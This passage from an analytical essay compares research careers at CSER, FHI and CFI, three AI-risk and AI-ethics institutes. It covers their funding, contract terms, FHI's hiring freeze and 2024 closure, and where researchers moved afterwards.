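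Of the five, Avin's career is probably the best evidence that the post itself made a difference. Avin arrived without a settled project and was leading a major AI report within three years. Whittlestone was convinced that AI mattered before applying to CFI, and Maas already had the legal and diplomatic experience that an AI governance institute would look for. For them, the Cambridge jobs may mainly have provided time, colleagues and a well-known affiliation, which they might have gotten without a full postdoctoral contract. Amritha Jayanti spent a summer at CSER as a visitor, wrote a report with Avin on autonomous weapons, and then got a position at Harvard's Belfer Center.

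The fairest comparison would be with finalists for the same posts in the same years who narrowly missed being hired. They would have had similar qualifications and faced the same job market. Someone could check, five years after each hiring round, how many people in each group were working on AI risk and how many had secure jobs. The comparison would have to cover everyone CSER hired, including those who left the field, and it should treat posts mainly about AI separately.

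Even then the sample would be small. If 10 of 20 people hired were working on AI risk after five years, compared with 6 of 20 runners-up, the gap would be 20 percentage points. The margin of error would be about 30 points either way, so chance alone could explain the gap. Adding shortlists from similar institutes would help, if the universities have kept them.

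## How the same career fared at FHI and CFI

The institutes most like CSER are FHI at Oxford and CFI at Cambridge. Both hired philosophers and other non-technical researchers to work on AI. FHI closed in 2024, while CFI is still open and belongs to the same parent institute as CSER.

| | CSER | FHI | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of AI | One of several risks | One of several subjects, but AI governance became the largest team | The whole programme, though only part of it concerns extreme risks |
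| Host | Institute for Technology and Humanity | Faculty of Philosophy | Institute for Technology and Humanity |
| Main funding | Grants and gifts, mostly with end dates | The Oxford Martin School, later Open Philanthropy | £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust at the start |
| Teaching | A master's degree since 2025, taught mainly by staff hired for it | None required | A master's degree, with several staff in teaching roles |
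| When money or support ended | Contracts ended with the grant unless CSER found more | One team left in 2021; Oxford let the last contracts lapse | Still open |

### A research job at FHI

Nick Bostrom started FHI in 2005 with enough money to employ a few people for three years. The money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had given Oxford more than £70 million. In its early years FHI worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, such as improving people's memory or intelligence.

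AI was a main subject at FHI from about 2011. In the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) describes FHI's first conference on AI, in January 2011, and the hiring of two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. In 2017 Allan Dafoe joined FHI to set up a programme on AI governance, which eventually became its largest team. A political scientist or lawyer interested in AI would therefore have had more colleagues in the same subject at FHI than at CSER.

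They would also have had an unusual amount of freedom. According to Ough's November 2024 magazine history, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, researchers did not have to teach, and the pressure to publish in academic journals fell over time. That pressure was stronger in the early years, when money was short, FHI took on less relevant projects to pay its bills, and faculty members from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels.

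FHI usually offered contracts of two or three years. Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, so FHI used short contracts to take chances on people who might turn out not to suit it. Sandberg guessed that about 30% of the people FHI hired were offered an extension, which would mean that about 70% had to find another job when their first contract ended. This was the normal arrangement rather than a result of the closure. There seems to be no comparable figure for CSER.

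For most of its life FHI depended on a handful of funders. Between 2005 and 2016, 60% of its money came from the Oxford Martin School, 20% from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20% from private donors. Open Philanthropy, an American foundation, gave £1.6 million in 2017. The next year it promised a second gift, which Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) described as worth up to £13.3 million, with £6 million committed at once and further money set aside for recruitment. It was the largest donation in the philosophy faculty's history.

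FHI grew to around 40 staff. In 2018 it launched a two-year Research Scholars Programme for promising young researchers, partly because many job applicants seemed too attached to narrow topics. It also began funding Oxford doctoral students, including some in law. The programme and the doctoral funding were probably the best ways in for someone without a technical background, and they began just as CSER was advertising its own most open posts.

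### The freeze and the closure

The philosophy faculty had always limited whom FHI could hire. Sandberg wrote that it was nearly impossible to appoint senior people from disciplines that belonged to other faculties, and that the rules also excluded people without a conventional academic career. CSER was more flexible about academic background, and for several advertised posts it accepted experience in policy or industry instead of a PhD.

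In 2020 the faculty went further and froze both hiring and fundraising. Much of the £13.3 million was never spent. According to Ough, the university occasionally relaxed the hiring freeze after negotiation, but by June 2022 FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size. Jan Kulveit, who had led a Covid forecasting project there, was offered money to extend it worldwide. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and the extension never happened.

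In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the Future of Humanity Institute's remaining staff, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024, according to its closing statement.

Sandberg and Bostrom, both of FHI, blamed the faculty. Sandberg called the final years "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". He said it had taken 308 emails to get one small grant paid into FHI's account, after both the funder and the university had approved it. Bostrom, quoted in the Oxford Times, said FHI came under pressure to conform because it belonged to a philosophy faculty although most of its researchers were not philosophers, and he called the result "death by bureaucracy".

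Oxford's public account was much shorter. A spokesperson told the newspaper that the university regularly considers how best to structure its research and had decided on that basis to close FHI. The spokesperson also said that FHI had made an important contribution and that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would probably continue its work. These remarks don't explain what was wrong with the existing structure. Bostrom told Ough that the university had privately given a more specific reason, which was that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI.

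The two accounts agree more than they seem to. The hundreds of emails it took for FHI to receive a grant also made a lot of work for the people who answered them. By then, FHI had grown larger than the faculty that housed it. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. The faculty therefore had little reason to put up with extra work for research it did not especially admire.

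Some of FHI's own people thought it had made matters worse. Sandberg admitted that it had not put enough effort into university politics. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked there before moving to CSER, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had designed the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with Oxford.

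The university also suspended Bostrom for part of 2023 while it investigated an offensive email from 1996, then accepted his apology as sincere and let him return. Bostrom said that Oxford denied any link between the email and the closure. The freeze, at least, began more than two years before the email came to light, so the email cannot explain it.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), a more conventional institute in Oxford, also closed, at the end of July 2025 after seven years. It studied how to do the most good, employed many philosophers and published widely in the leading philosophy journals. In 2024 Ough had pointed to it as an institute that had survived the same faculty's bureaucracy. GPI gave no reason on its farewell page, so the faculty may have had nothing to do with the closure. A philosopher who had chosen GPI as the safer employer would have been looking for work only fifteen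 months after FHI's staff.

### Where FHI's researchers went

FHI's AI governance team moved out of the university in 2021, before the institute closed, to escape the faculty's restrictions. It became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an independent organisation. Sandberg, a sympathetic observer, considered it one of the leading institutions in its field by 2024. The researchers who moved with it lost only their Oxford affiliation and continued to work on the same subject with the same colleagues.

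Senior staff at FHI discussed leaving the university, joining one of its colleges or moving to the physics faculty, but none of these plans worked out. Ough reports that they hesitated to leave because they valued the connection with Oxford. A famous university's name is one of the main attractions of a postdoctoral job, but at FHI it also kept people in an institute that could not freely hire or raise money.

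Several senior people continued in related work. Toby Ord, a philosopher, went to work on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, and Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI. Less is known about the junior researchers, most of whom left during the freeze. Sandberg wrote that they had "gone on to great things", and Ough wrote that FHI alumni now work in AI companies, think tanks and government. Neither gave numbers, and both could easily have overlooked people who left the field.

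### CFI and its money

Cambridge announced CFI in December 2015, and it opened the next year as an offshoot of CSER. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, provided £10 million, according to Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. CFI's partners were the Oxford Martin School, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley.

Everyone at CFI works on AI, but much of the work has little to do with catastrophe. Its programmes have covered trust in AI, the stories people tell about it, justice, the nature of intelligence, and philosophy and ethics. The AI:FAR programme is the most concerned with extreme risks. A philosopher would probably have more colleagues at CFI than at CSER if they wanted to study fairness or machine minds, but perhaps not if they wanted to study human extinction.

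CFI's current funding is harder to identify. The Leverhulme money would come to £1 million a year if spread over the ten years since 2016, and it is unclear whether any is left. Teaching probably brings in some of the rest. In May 2026, the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff* listed an associate professor at CFI who directed a master's course and an assistant professor in charge of admissions. Like CSER, CFI has moved towards jobs that the university needs for as long as students enrol, a protection FHI never had.

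Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance, is now CFI's executive director. According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams*, Stephen Cave remains academic director and co-directs the parent institute. When she was appointed, Adams praised CFI's research on the "societal impacts and implications of AI" and spoke of shaping AI in the public interest. That broad aim could include extreme risks without giving them priority.

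The institute had 27 academic staff in May 2026. Of the first 15 in alphabetical order, eight belonged to CFI, five to the Centre for Human-Inspired AI and two to CSER, the director and Shahar Avin. The other 12 could change the proportions, but CFI looks like the larger employer. Three of its eight were assistant research professors, the grade Avin now holds at CSER. The list leaves out research associates, so it is a poor guide to how many junior jobs CFI has.

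People can move between these institutes, as one of the eight did. Lucius Caviola worked at GPI, where he studied how people think about human extinction and about AI systems that might have feelings. He is now the assistant professor in charge of admissions at CFI. His field is psychology and the Cambridge post is in social science, so the move did not require a technical background.

Jess Whittlestone worked across CSER and CFI before the two centres shared a parent institute, the Institute for Technology and Humanity. If Cambridge ever stopped supporting the institute, both centres could be in trouble. They are still better placed than FHI was, because Cambridge created the institute partly to house them, while FHI was in a department with other priorities.

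### A philosopher hired by Google DeepMind

Henry Shevlin is the best recent example of where a philosopher can go from CFI. Varsity, Cambridge's student newspaper, reported the appointment in *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new 'Philosopher' role*. From May 2026, Shevlin was to work at Google DeepMind on machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and readiness for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

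Shevlin had come to Cambridge in 2017 and become associate director of CFI. He ran its educational programme and co-directed Kinds of Intelligence, a project that examines general intelligence in AI. His research in the philosophy of mind covered consciousness, creativity and what large language models can do. CFI had let him pursue these questions for almost nine years before an AI company created a job to match.

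Shevlin kept a part-time teaching and research role at CFI, a more comfortable arrangement than FHI's last staff had. The appointment shows that an AI company will hire a philosopher for philosophical work. But it came after a long career at Cambridge, and the post, called "Philosopher", was newly created. Such openings are uncommon, so a new postdoctoral researcher should not expect to follow the same path within two or three years.

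### Who employs the AI:FAR team

For someone whose main interest is AI risk, the joint team, AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), matters more than either centre as a whole. It studies how AI might have extreme or long-lasting effects, designs ways to reduce the danger, and works with governments and companies to put them into practice. When the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk advertised its AI risk and foresight post in 2022, it told applicants that some of their colleagues in the team would be from CFI.

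AI:FAR therefore does not seem to employ researchers itself. Each researcher holds a post at one centre or the other, and the team appears to have shifted mainly to CFI. The clearest case is its director, Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose University of Cambridge staff profile, *Sean O hEigeartaigh*, gave CFI as his department by May 2024. He had left CSER's staff by January 2025, when its list of alumni still described him as programme director of AI:FAR.

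John Burden, who was on the same list, was not listed on the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* page in May 2026. That page covers both centres, so Burden had probably left the institute by then or held a post elsewhere in Cambridge.

An applicant interested in AI should look first to CFI, which studies only AI and is where AI:FAR's director is based. They should also consider CSER, which advertised the team's 2022 jobs and still employs Avin. Which centre employs someone in AI:FAR may make little difference to their daily work. It could matter more when the funding ends, because that centre would have to find the money to renew their contract.
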